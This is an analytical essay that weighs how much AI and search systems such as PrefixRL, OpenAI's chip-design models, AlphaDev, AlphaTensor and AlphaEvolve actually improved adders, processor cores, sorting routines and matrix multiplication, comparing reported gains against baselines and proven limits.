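In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to design adders at Nvidia. Adders are among the most studied circuits in computing. The difficulty in designing them is that a carry from the lowest position may travel all the way to the highest, and a simple adder has to wait for it.

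Faster adders work out in advance what each block of positions will do with a carry. A block has G = 1 if it generates a carry by itself, and P = 1 if it passes on a carry that arrives from below. Two neighbouring blocks merge into one by this rule:

G = G_high OR (P_high AND G_low)

P = P_high AND P_low

The merges can be grouped in any way without changing the result. Finding every carry requires the merged values of positions 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on, and a circuit that computes such a series is called a prefix circuit. With four positions, a simple chain takes three merges in three steps. Merging positions 2 and 3 at the same time as positions 0 and 1 brings the total to four merges but takes only two steps.

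Marc Snir proved in 1986 that the number of merges plus the number of steps is at least 2n − 2 for n positions. Both four-position circuits meet this bound. For 32 positions in five steps, the bound is 57 merges, and a well-known design that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 uses 80. But merges and steps only approximate area and delay. In Sklansky's adder, one merge feeds its result to 16 others, which makes it slow or requires larger gates.

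PrefixRL starts from a simple chain or from Sklansky's circuit and adds or removes one merge at a time, while a separate routine restores any missing connections. After each change, an open-source synthesis tool builds the adder for four target delays, and the reward is the reduction in area and delay. Each evaluation took about 36 seconds for 64-bit adders. The team ran many evaluations in parallel and finished the 500,000 training steps in about five days. It trained agents with 15 different weightings of area against delay to produce adders ranging from small to fast.

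| Adder | Baselines | Area saved at most or many delays | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Standard designs, simulated annealing, pruned exhaustive search | 2–8% | 16.0% |
| 64-bit | Standard designs, 1,100 adders from a search guided by machine learning | 12–20% | 30.2% |

The savings are measured at equal delay and were largest at short delays. Roy and colleagues see the better results at 64 bits as evidence that reinforcement learning handles larger problems well. That may be right, but only the 32-bit comparison included annealing and pruned search, so some of the difference may come from weaker baselines at 64 bits.

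The team also compared its adders with those built into a commercial synthesis tool, a tougher baseline. It took seven adders it had optimized using an open 45 nm cell library and had the commercial tool build them with an industrial 8 nm library. The team's adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own at every delay target except the shortest. With the open-source tool, the savings had been largest at short delays, so the 16% and 30% figures may not carry over to commercial chips.

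The team also trained a version of PrefixRL using a simple formula for area and delay instead of synthesis. The formula gave each merge an area of 1 and a delay that rose with the number of merges it fed. By this measure, the resulting 32-bit adders beat those from annealing, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay. But synthesis could make Sklansky's adder both smaller and faster than these adders were after synthesis. As with macro placement, the search had improved a proxy that was a poor guide to which of two good designs was better.

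### OpenAI's own chip

PrefixRL can design only prefix circuits, whereas a language model can edit any RTL code. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to make such edits, removed unneeded bits from a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues gave no figure for the saving and reported that synthesis tools had independently identified the same unneeded bits. The edit therefore improved the code but probably saved little or nothing in the finished chip.

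*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on November 18, 2026, reports larger gains, some of them in Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models. The figures below come from *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

| Circuit | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less cell area, and one clock cycle instead of two |
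| Jalapeño adder | About 15% less cell area, still two cycles |
| Jalapeño vector unit | About 13% less cell area (estimate) |
| Jalapeño matrix unit | About 10% less cell area (estimate) |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better power, performance and area |
| Blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage improvement in the same measures |

The models reorganized logic, moved work between clock cycles, let operations share hardware and reduced the amount of data stored between stages. The most striking result is the multiplier, which shrank even though it now does the same work in one cycle instead of two, a change that normally requires larger gates. Removing the registers between the two stages would have saved some area, and the original may also have had time to spare. 雷峰网 notes that OpenAI has not published the circuits from before and after the change, so outsiders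 can't tell what kind of multiplier the new one replaced.

With the shorter latency, each result arrives a tick sooner, but the new multiplier doesn't necessarily do more multiplications per second. If the old one could already accept a new pair of numbers at every tick, the new one accepts them at the same rate.

OpenAI confirmed the changes while testing the manufactured chip. This is good evidence that the new circuits work, but it can't confirm the 13% and 10% figures without a second Jalapeño that has the old circuits. Those figures also cover only the standard cells in the two units. If these cells occupied 30% of the chip, for example, the saving would be 3 to 4% of the whole chip.

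The baseline was probably not very mature. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team went from initial design to manufacturing in nine months. Engineers have studied multipliers for as long as adders, but few teams on that schedule could have spent years refining their own. OpenAI began using its models on the chip in early 2025 (GPT-4o according to 凤凰网, o3-mini according to 雷峰网). Either would be far behind the models of late 2026, but the early models still found savings that the conventional design process had missed.

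### AMD's processors

AMD's graphics processors are a much better test because their blocks had already been optimized for years. 雷峰网 writes that even a 1 or 2% gain is hard to achieve in a design at that stage. OpenAI's models rewrote code for arithmetic, control and moving data. Synopsys design tools then checked that each block still behaved as before and measured the effect on power, performance and area. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and others into the design files for later products. It also verified the smaller gains on the CPU blocks.

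A faulty chip can cost a manufacturer many millions of dollars, so AMD's decision to use the changes is strong evidence that they are correct and worth having. It is weaker evidence for the 14% figure, which depends on how the companies combined power, area and performance into one score. They haven't disclosed the weighting. If the score is power times area divided by performance, a block with 5% less power, 5% less area and 5% more performance scores 14% better, because 0.95 × 0.95 / 1.05 is about 0.86. A 14% reduction in area alone would give the same result.

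The 14% is also a maximum. OpenAI hasn't given an average or said how many blocks the models worked on and how many they failed to improve. If the models improved one block by 14% and nineteen others by 1%, the average would be under 2%. The best of many results also tends to include some luck, since small changes in the code can shift what design tools produce. There are no measurements yet from finished AMD chips, where long wires or a new slowest path could reduce the improvement the tools predicted.

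OpenAI compares the work to about a year of ordinary progress, completed in less than five months. If that is accurate, the main benefit was finding improvements sooner, because AMD's engineers would have found similar ones themselves in about a year. The blocks would still have had room for improvement. The CPU result suggests that this room varies between mature designs, though a single-digit gain could be anything from 1% to 9%.

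### The open-core benchmark

OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, which, unlike AMD's blocks, anyone can inspect. In one task, a model had to make an existing core faster by editing its RTL code. In the other, it had to design a core from scratch, given a written specification and an interface template. The score combined instructions completed per clock cycle, measured on programs the model hadn't seen, with a clock speed estimated by the open-source synthesis tool Yosys. A core scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original.

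The benchmark had 9,881 scored runs. When editing existing code with about 112,000 tokens of text per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, and its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All five models scored higher when they started from the specification instead of existing code. This may be partly because they could then leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some extra instructions.

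These scores measure skill at designing processors, but they provide little evidence of how much an already optimized design can be improved. PicoRV32's designer prioritized small size over speed, and it typically takes about four clock cycles per instruction. With 16 times the area, a designer can add a longer pipeline, better branch prediction and several arithmetic units that work in parallel, all of which are standard in larger processors. A faster core of that size meets a different requirement from PicoRV32, just as a printed bracket meets a different requirement from one that had to be milled.

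*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a processor from the University of Tokyo that language-model agents developed from a very simple core. It can start three instructions at once and run them out of order. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. On the CoreMark benchmark, it does 2.2 times as much work per clock cycle as VexRiscv, a small open-source core, but it uses 15.7 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic units. Measured in those units, it would just fit under a ceiling of 16 times VexRiscv's size.

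The Tokyo core does 12% more work per cycle than NaxRiscv, another open-source core, but NaxRiscv finishes about 6% more work per second because its clock is faster. NaxRiscv also uses less than half as many logic units. The comparison is rough because NaxRiscv's published figures come from a faster grade of FPGA with a different memory and compiler setup.

*A State Augmented Modeling Method for Architecture Exploration in High-Level Synthesis* (2026) makes a closer comparison with Ibex, using cores generated from a more abstract description than RTL. One core did 6% more work per cycle than Ibex but 3% less per second because its clock was slower, and it used nearly three times as many logic units. A second version, optimized for area, did 3% more work per second than Ibex with only 2% more logic units, though it needed more than twice as many one-bit registers. OpenAI's benchmark would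 better test how much room for improvement remains if it capped the area at that of the original core and required all of the original's features. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI sees a need for stricter limits on features and area, and for timing checks after physical synthesis.

### A gain that lasted 237 iterations

A short test also gave a misleading result in the Tokyo project. The agents added a better branch predictor, which guesses which instructions will come next, and a small memory for subroutine return addresses. The new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one in a 10-iteration run of CoreMark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations, which is long enough to meet the benchmark's minimum running time of ten seconds.

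Itoh and Kadomoto report that the agents traced the problem by measuring each iteration separately. From iteration 2 to iteration 237, the new core used 2.62% fewer cycles than the old one. It slowed abruptly at iteration 238 and did not recover, using 10.29% more cycles than the old core from then until iteration 2,000.

The fault was in a different predictor, which decides whether an instruction that reads memory must wait for earlier writes to finish. Reading too early can fetch an out-of-date value, and the processor then has to repeat the read. After one such repeat, the predictor stored a setting that made the instruction wait for older writes every time. The instruction then never read too early again, so the predictor received no new information that could change the setting. The waiting instruction also took up a slot that others could have used. The agents found that clearing the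 stored entry removed the sudden slowdown in a 400-iteration simulation.

The old core was an intermediate version from the same project, so the 9.98% doesn't measure how much a mature processor could still be improved. The slower core still computed the right answers, so equivalence checking, which proves only that the answers are always right, could not have revealed the slowdown. Finding it required a long run, and simulating all 8,000 iterations of the final core took 3.9 hours. The same test took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to build the design for it. The agents rejected the new version after two FPGA runs, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result.

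## How much faster did machine-discovered routines make sorting?

A computer can also save time by running fewer or better instructions on the same circuits. Sorting is an obvious target, because programs do it constantly and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s. In 2023 DeepMind announced that AlphaDev, its reinforcement-learning system for writing short programs, had cut a widely used C++ library's sorting time by up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for very long ones. Most of the 70% came from a programming technique that specialists already knew.

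### Why libraries have routines for three items

Many sorting functions are based on quicksort, which picks one item, moves the smaller items to one side and the larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side the same way. Splitting a piece of three items takes longer than sorting it directly, so libraries switch to simpler methods once the pieces are short. The C++ library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, has separate routines for three, four and five items, which a single long sort can call thousands of times.

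Programmers can write such a routine as a sorting network, a fixed list of pairs of positions. For each pair in turn, the program compares the two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting three items takes three of these steps, sorting four takes five, and sorting five takes nine. The steps are the same whatever the data, so the program needs no branches, which are points where the processor runs one of two sets of instructions. A processor loses time when it wrongly predicts which way a branch will go, which happens often with unsorted data.

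On Intel and AMD processors, each compare-and-swap step takes four instructions. The first copies one item to a spare register, the second compares the two items, and the other two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a particular result. Loading each item from memory and storing it back takes two more instructions. A three-item network has three compare-and-swap steps, so it takes 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 instructions. This was the human benchmark that AlphaDev had to beat for three items, and the benchmarks for four and five items were 28 and 46 instructions.

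### A game whose moves are instructions

AlphaDev starts each game with an empty program. Before it adds each instruction, its input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test lists. The reward rises with the number of items in the right place and falls with the program's length or running time. Mankowitz and colleagues used length for the fixed-size routines, where length was almost perfectly correlated with running time.

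Testing can prove that these programs are correct because they only copy and compare values. A program that sorts every possible ordering of three items will therefore sort any three numbers. There are 13 orderings of three items, counting ties, but 541 of five and 47,293 of seven. Ordinary sorting networks allow a shortcut, which is to test only lists of zeros and ones. This shortcut can fail for programs that use conditional moves, and Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They found a restriction that makes the shortcut valid for such programs. With this restriction, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

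### The instruction that could go

AlphaDev's three-item routine has 17 instructions, one fewer than the network. Call the items a, b and c. The older routine works like this:

1. Compare b and c. Call the smaller one m and the larger one M.
2. Compare a and M. The larger of these is the largest of all three and goes in third place. Call the smaller one t.
3. Compare t and m. The smaller goes in first place and the larger in second.

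Step 3 begins by copying t into the register that will hold the first-place value. If m is no larger than t, the program then overwrites that copy with m. If t is smaller than m, the register must contain t. But m is never larger than M, so t is also smaller than M. Since t is the smaller of a and M, it must equal a, which the register has held since the start. The copy is therefore unnecessary in both cases, and AlphaDev's version leaves it out.

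For the list 1, 3, 2, for example, m is 2, M is 3 and t is 1, which equals a. Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the "swap move" and describe it as computing the minimum of two values instead of three. In their announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), they compare it to move 37, a famous surprise by DeepMind's Go program. Justine Tunney, who maintains a C library, explained in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023) that the deleted line looks as if it does something but does nothing.

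The same deletion works in three places in the five-item network, cutting it from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev also found a 42-instruction version, but DeepMind gave LLVM the 43-instruction one because it was faster once translated into C++. For four items, AlphaDev only matched the network's 28 instructions.

### From 70% to about 1%

DeepMind timed LLVM's sorting function with its old small routines and with the new ones. The table shows how much less time the new version took to sort 32-bit integers.

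| Items in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no clear difference |

The reported 1.7% improvement for long lists is the ARM result. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested 64-bit integers and floating-point numbers. For the longest list, the nine results range from 2.8% less time to 1.2% more, with an average of about 1% less.

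The gain drops sharply between 5 and 16 items because LLVM's function sorts most short pieces by another method, insertion sort, which adds items one at a time to a sorted list. Beyond 16 items, the saving per item hardly grows, but the total time per item does, because a longer list has to be split more times. On the ARM processor, the new routines saved 0.8 nanoseconds per item in a list of 1,024 and 0.9 in a list of 262,144, while the total time per item rose from 28.5 to 51.8 nanoseconds.

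If the small routines gain as much inside a long sort as they do alone, Amdahl's law implies that they took up about 3% of the long sort's time, since a 61% saving in their time saved only 1.7% overall. Even reducing their time to zero would have made the long sort only about 3% faster.

Results elsewhere depended on the surrounding program. Tunney's quicksort in C sorted 255 megabytes per second with routines like AlphaDev's and 275 without them. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) made merge sort 1.5 to 2 times as fast on random lists by adding AlphaDev's routines for six, seven and eight items. The same routines made almost no difference to quicksort on such lists. Their baseline kept splitting until each piece was a single item, which good libraries avoid. The experiment therefore shows the value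 of having some routine for short pieces, but it doesn't show the value of AlphaDev's in particular because it didn't compare them with ordinary sorting networks of the same sizes.

### What the branch-free code contributed

LLVM's old routines had many branches and were not sorting networks. The new ones removed the branches and used AlphaDev's shorter instruction sequences. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes for the speed-up but do not say how much each contributed.

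Two cases help to separate the effect of saving instructions from other causes of the speedup. AlphaDev saved no instructions in the four-item routine, yet sorting four items took 58 to 70% less time. Sorting three integers on ARM processors took half as long as before, although AlphaDev had no spare copies to delete. Tunney shows that a three-item network needs none on ARM, because the processor can write the result of a conditional choice to a separate register.

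In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) timed a branching three-item routine at 27.7 milliseconds over their test set. An ordinary C++ version without branches took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. On that evidence, the entire gain came from removing the branches, and the instruction AlphaDev deleted made no measurable difference.

The 2023 paper also compares AlphaDev's routines with human benchmarks that already used sorting networks. For routines that accept any list of up to three, four or five items, AlphaDev's took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time, respectively. These modest gains are the fairest measure of what the search itself added. AlphaDev's largest improvement outside sorting was a routine for reading compressed integers that ran three times as fast as Google's. It again replaced branching code with branch-free code.

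AlphaDev's baseline, LLVM's small sorting routines, was old and widely used, but it was well behind the best that people knew how to write. Programmers knew about branch-free sorting before AlphaDev. Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders had tested many versions of it on lists of 2 to 16 items in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020), which the AlphaDev paper cites. DeepMind says that nobody had changed LLVM's routines for over a decade. The size of the gain from a published technique suggests that this was due to a lack of effort rather than difficulty. When DeepMind submitted the new code in January 2022, one reviewer, Arthur O'Dwyer (2022), assumed that "we don't really care" how fast the function sorts four items or fewer.

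### Shorter, faster and provably shortest

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. The check covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days. Within weeks, Neri published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). The first has 14 instructions and saves space by repeating a loop. The second has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of the three comparisons into a single number, then uses a small table to look up where each item belongs.

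The proof and the counterexamples can both be right, because Neri's programs use instructions that AlphaDev's game did not include. Ullrich and Hack repeated the proof for programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves. They found that the shortest program for sorting three items has 11 instructions, or 17 with the six loads and stores, which agrees with DeepMind's figure. They also proved that sorting four items takes at least 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores.

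Their method builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each program does to every ordering of the items. It drops a program if it has erased an item, or if some ordering can no longer be sorted within the remaining instructions. If two programs have the same effect on every ordering, it keeps only one. The proof for four items took two weeks on an ordinary PC. When the search could also discard unpromising programs, which gives up the guarantee, it found routines for three, four and five items in 0.1 seconds, 2.4 seconds and 11 minutes. AlphaDev had taken about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17 hours on Google's AI chips.

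With a proved minimum, the headroom in instruction count is exact:

| Items | Human network | AlphaDev | Proved minimum | Headroom in the human network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 | none |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | unknown | at least 8.7% |

AlphaDev shortened the three-item routine as much as possible, and the four-item routine could not be shortened. The four-item proof does not, however, rule out a shorter program with more registers, because Ullrich and Hack's count of possible programs implies that they allowed only one spare register, while AlphaDev's four-item routine uses two. For five items, Ullrich and Hack's best routine is one instruction longer than AlphaDev's.

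The figures also depend on which instructions are allowed. If any Intel instruction is allowed, Neri's 15-instruction routine raises the room for improvement in sorting three items to at least 17%. If loops are also allowed, the 14-instruction routine raises it to 22%.

Program length is only a proxy for speed. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three items. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. The fastest beat AlphaDev's by 13%, though some of that lead is bound to be luck, because it was the best of thousands of timings. Inside a quicksort, the lead shrank to under 4%. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the processor and compiler. But when Ullrich and Hack timed the routines on their own, the C++ version took about 6%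 longer than AlphaDev's, so which one is faster depends on the test.

Larger gains came from vector instructions, which are available on many processors. These work on several numbers at once and include direct commands for finding the smaller or larger of two values. Ullrich and Hack's routines built from these commands took 21 to 28% less time than their best routines built from conditional moves. On Tunney's computer, a Google library that uses vector instructions throughout sorted 1,155 megabytes per second, more than four times as fast as the quicksort with AlphaDev-style routines. The library takes up about 24 kilobytes, compared with 181 bytes for Tunney's simplest version. Sorting could therefore be sped up much more than was possible within the game AlphaDev played.

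### Earlier searches for short programs

Programs that look for the best possible sequence of instructions are called superoptimizers, after one that Massalin described in 1987. Massalin's program tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one did the required job. It produced surprisingly short code, but the number of sequences grows so fast with length that it could handle only about a dozen instructions.

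STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013, can search a larger space of programs than methods that guarantee finding the shortest one. It makes random changes to a program, scores each result for correctness and speed, and sometimes accepts a worse version, much as simulated annealing does.

DeepMind built its own version of STOKE for sorting and gave it at least as much computing as AlphaDev. It never found the shortest routines when it started from an empty program, but it matched AlphaDev's length for three, four and five items when it started from a correct sorting network. Ullrich and Hack list its search times for these as 0.4 seconds, 0.6 seconds and just under six hours, all shorter than AlphaDev's. An engineer improving a mature design always has the existing design to start from, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the routines that went into the library.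 Reinforcement learning did better on routines that have to branch on the length of the list, where the STOKE-like search got stuck near its starting point and timing every program was impractical.

But a general-purpose tool might not have found the savings. When Ullrich and Hack ran the original STOKE, it failed to find the shortest routine for sorting three items, even when they started it from a sorting network. DeepMind's version of STOKE had extensively tuned settings and a scoring rule written for sorting.

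### The code in the library since then

LLVM accepted DeepMind's routines in April 2022, more than a year before the paper came out. In August 2024 the maintainer Nikolas Klauser rewrote part of the sorting function in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024). The project withdrew the change because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs. It restored the change in October, when Klauser explained that the rewrite also fixed an earlier slowdown.

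LLVM's rewritten code still contains AlphaDev's swap move, once in the three-item routine and three times in the five-item one. The four-item routine is the ordinary network of five swaps. The library uses these three routines only to sort plain numbers into ascending or descending order, and still uses branching routines for text and other data. The same file now has a branch-free way of splitting long lists, which compares up to 64 items with the dividing value and records each result as a single bit. This extends branch-free code, which accounted for most of the 70% speedup, to the part of a long sort that AlphaDev's routines could not affect.

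## How far did machines improve matrix multiplication?

Computers spend far more time multiplying matrices than sorting lists, because training and running a neural network consist largely of matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have been finding faster ways to do it since 1969. In 2025 AlphaEvolve cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices from 49 to 48, or 2%. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model made a far larger advance for enormous matrices, and then proved that no method can do better. Neither result has made ordinary computing faster yet.

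### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is found by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding up the results. For 2-by-2 matrices, each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in total. For n-by-n matrices, the total is n³.

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with only seven. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, he had reportedly set out to prove that this was impossible. His method starts with seven products:

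- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

For example, m₃ + m₅ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct top-right entry.

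Strassen's formulas take 18 additions and subtractions, 14 more than the standard method. Saving one multiplication doesn't justify the extra work when the entries are single numbers, but each a and b can also stand for a block of a larger matrix. The order of factors matters when multiplying blocks, and the formulas still hold because they always put the factor from A before the factor from B. An 8-by-8 matrix is a 2-by-2 table of 4-by-4 blocks, so the formulas turn one 8-by-8 multiplication into seven 4-by-4 ones, and each of those splits in the same way. Every doubling of n therefore increases the number of multiplications by a factor of 7 instead of 8. At n = 1,024, after ten doublings, Strassen's method needs 282 million multiplications and the standard method needs 1.07 billion.

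Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying 2-by-2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. The standard method uses eight, so Strassen's method, which uses seven, made the largest reduction possible at this size. Larger sizes are much harder. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) notes that researchers had not fully solved even the 3-by-3 case. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary.

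### What the exponent measures

Researchers describe such schemes with a three-dimensional array, called a tensor, that records which entries of A and B contribute to which entry of the answer. For 2-by-2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, with a 1 in eight of them and a 0 in the rest. Each multiplication in a scheme like Strassen's corresponds to a simple array, and the scheme is correct if these arrays add up to the tensor. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of simple arrays that add up to it, which is 7 for 2-by-2 matrices.

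A small scheme sets a speed for large matrices through recursion. As Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain, if r products are enough for n-by-n matrices, then

ω ≤ log r / log n

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of the matrix size that the number of arithmetic operations can approach. Strassen's scheme gives an upper bound on ω of log 7/log 2, or about 2.807. Applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products, which gives the same bound. A scheme with 48 products gives a bound of about 2.792.

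### AlphaTensor and a reply within days

In October 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which *DeepMind's AlphaTensor Discovers New Matrix Multiplication Algorithm* describes as an extension of AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program, to mathematics. AlphaTensor's game begins with the full tensor. Each move subtracts one simple array, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Since each move stands for one multiplication, the shortest game gives the scheme with the fewest multiplications. The game is hard because the number of possible moves is enormous and a player usually can't tell halfway through whether the remaining array is close to zero.

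AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices from 49 to 47, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme in this arithmetic can rely on unwanted terms cancelling when they appear twice, whereas with ordinary numbers they would add up. AlphaTensor also lowered the count for 5-by-5 matrices from 98 to 96 in the same arithmetic.

That 5-by-5 record lasted a few days. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed AlphaTensor's scheme step by step and removed one more multiplication, which brought the count to 95. They then developed the approach into a general search method based on "flips". If a scheme contains the products u·v and u·v′, which share the factor u, a flip replaces them with u·(v + v′) and u·v′, then corrects the outputs by subtracting the second product wherever the first is used. The number of products stays the same, but their factors change.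 After many random flips, two products sometimes end up with the same pair of factors, and one can be removed.

Flips need no neural network, so the reply suggests that the old 5-by-5 record in binary arithmetic was weak because few people had searched there. Kauers and Moosbauer did, however, start from AlphaTensor's result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* also expected binary arithmetic to contain odd schemes that work "by coincidence".

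### AlphaEvolve finds a scheme with 48

AlphaEvolve searched for the 4-by-4 scheme indirectly, by improving a program that looks for schemes using gradient-based optimization. Novikov and colleagues gave it a bare outline of that program to start from. Such a program starts with a fixed number of random products, such as 48, and adjusts their coefficients to reduce the difference between the sum of their arrays and the full tensor. If the difference falls close to zero, the program rounds the coefficients to simple values and checks that the scheme is exactly right.

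Most such runs get stuck, so two of Google's Gemini models proposed changes to the program. A fast model supplied many ideas, and a slower one supplied better ones. The final version came from 15 successive edits, which changed the rule for adjusting the coefficients, the random starting values, the way of measuring error and the settings to try. These edits required more knowledge of numerical optimization than of matrices.

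AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. In their full paper, Novikov and colleagues reported better schemes for 14 of the 54 matrix shapes they tried, mostly saving one to three multiplications. For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched Laderman's 23. For 5-by-5 matrices, it matched the 93 that Moosbauer and Michael Poole had reached a few months earlier with flips.

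Some coefficients in AlphaEvolve's 4-by-4 scheme were complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers, the scheme's 48 complex multiplications can take more computation than Strassen's 49 real ones. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers and kept the number of multiplications at 48. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still lists 48 as the best known count.

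Some news reports called AlphaEvolve's scheme the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years. The web page *AlphaEvolve matrix multiplication discovery* points out that Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman assumed that the entries commute, meaning that xy = yx, and that one can divide by two. Winograd had shown in 1968 how commuting numbers save multiplications:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

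The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so one can calculate each once and reuse it for a whole row or column of answers. For 4-by-4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, as many as AlphaEvolve's scheme. But Winograd's identity fails when the entries are matrices, which don't commute, so neither his method nor Waksman's can be applied recursively. AlphaEvolve's can, so the right baseline for it was Strassen's method, which can also be applied recursively and takes 49 multiplications.

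Reducing 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2.0% for a 4-by-4 matrix, and the saving grows with each level of recursion. It is 4.0% for a 16-by-16 matrix, which takes two levels, and 1 − (48/49)⁶, or 11.6%, for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which takes six. These figures count only multiplications.

### Why libraries rarely use fast schemes

If additions are counted as well as multiplications, one level of Strassen's method takes fewer operations than the standard method for n × n matrices when n is larger than 15. The standard method takes 2n³ − n² operations. One level of Strassen's method takes seven standard multiplications of half-size blocks and 18 block additions, or 1.75n³ + 2.75n² operations in total. The two totals are equal at n = 15.

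On real processors the threshold is about a hundred times higher. In a standard multiplication, a processor loads a number from memory and uses it many times. In a block addition it uses each number once, so it spends most of the time waiting for memory. Strassen's method also needs space for intermediate blocks. Many recent processors have special circuits for standard multiplication of small blocks, so the multiplications his method saves take even less time compared with the additions it introduces.

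In 2018 Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn wrote a version of Strassen's method for Nvidia's V100 graphics processor that merged the additions with the multiplications to reduce memory traffic. With one level of recursion, it began to outperform Nvidia's own library at a matrix size of 1,536 and ran up to 1.11 times as fast. Counting only multiplications, the largest possible speedup was 8/7, or 1.14. With two levels, it began to outperform the library only at a size of 7,680 and ran up to 1.19 times as fast, compared with a limit of 1.31.

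The overhead of two levels on that processor was thus several times larger than the 2% saved by using 48 multiplications instead of 49. The 12% saving is even harder to reach because it takes six levels of a 4-by-4 scheme. If the smallest blocks have to be about 1,000 numbers wide, six levels require a matrix about 4 million wide, which would fill some 70 terabytes.

DeepMind also trained AlphaTensor to minimize measured running time on particular processors, and reported that the resulting schemes multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual method. Huang and colleagues had gained about as much on the V100 with Strassen's 1969 scheme, though at other matrix sizes. The commenter on *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* suspected that DeepMind's speed-up on the V100 came partly from quirks of XLA, Google's compiler, and that nobody had optimized the baseline aggressively.

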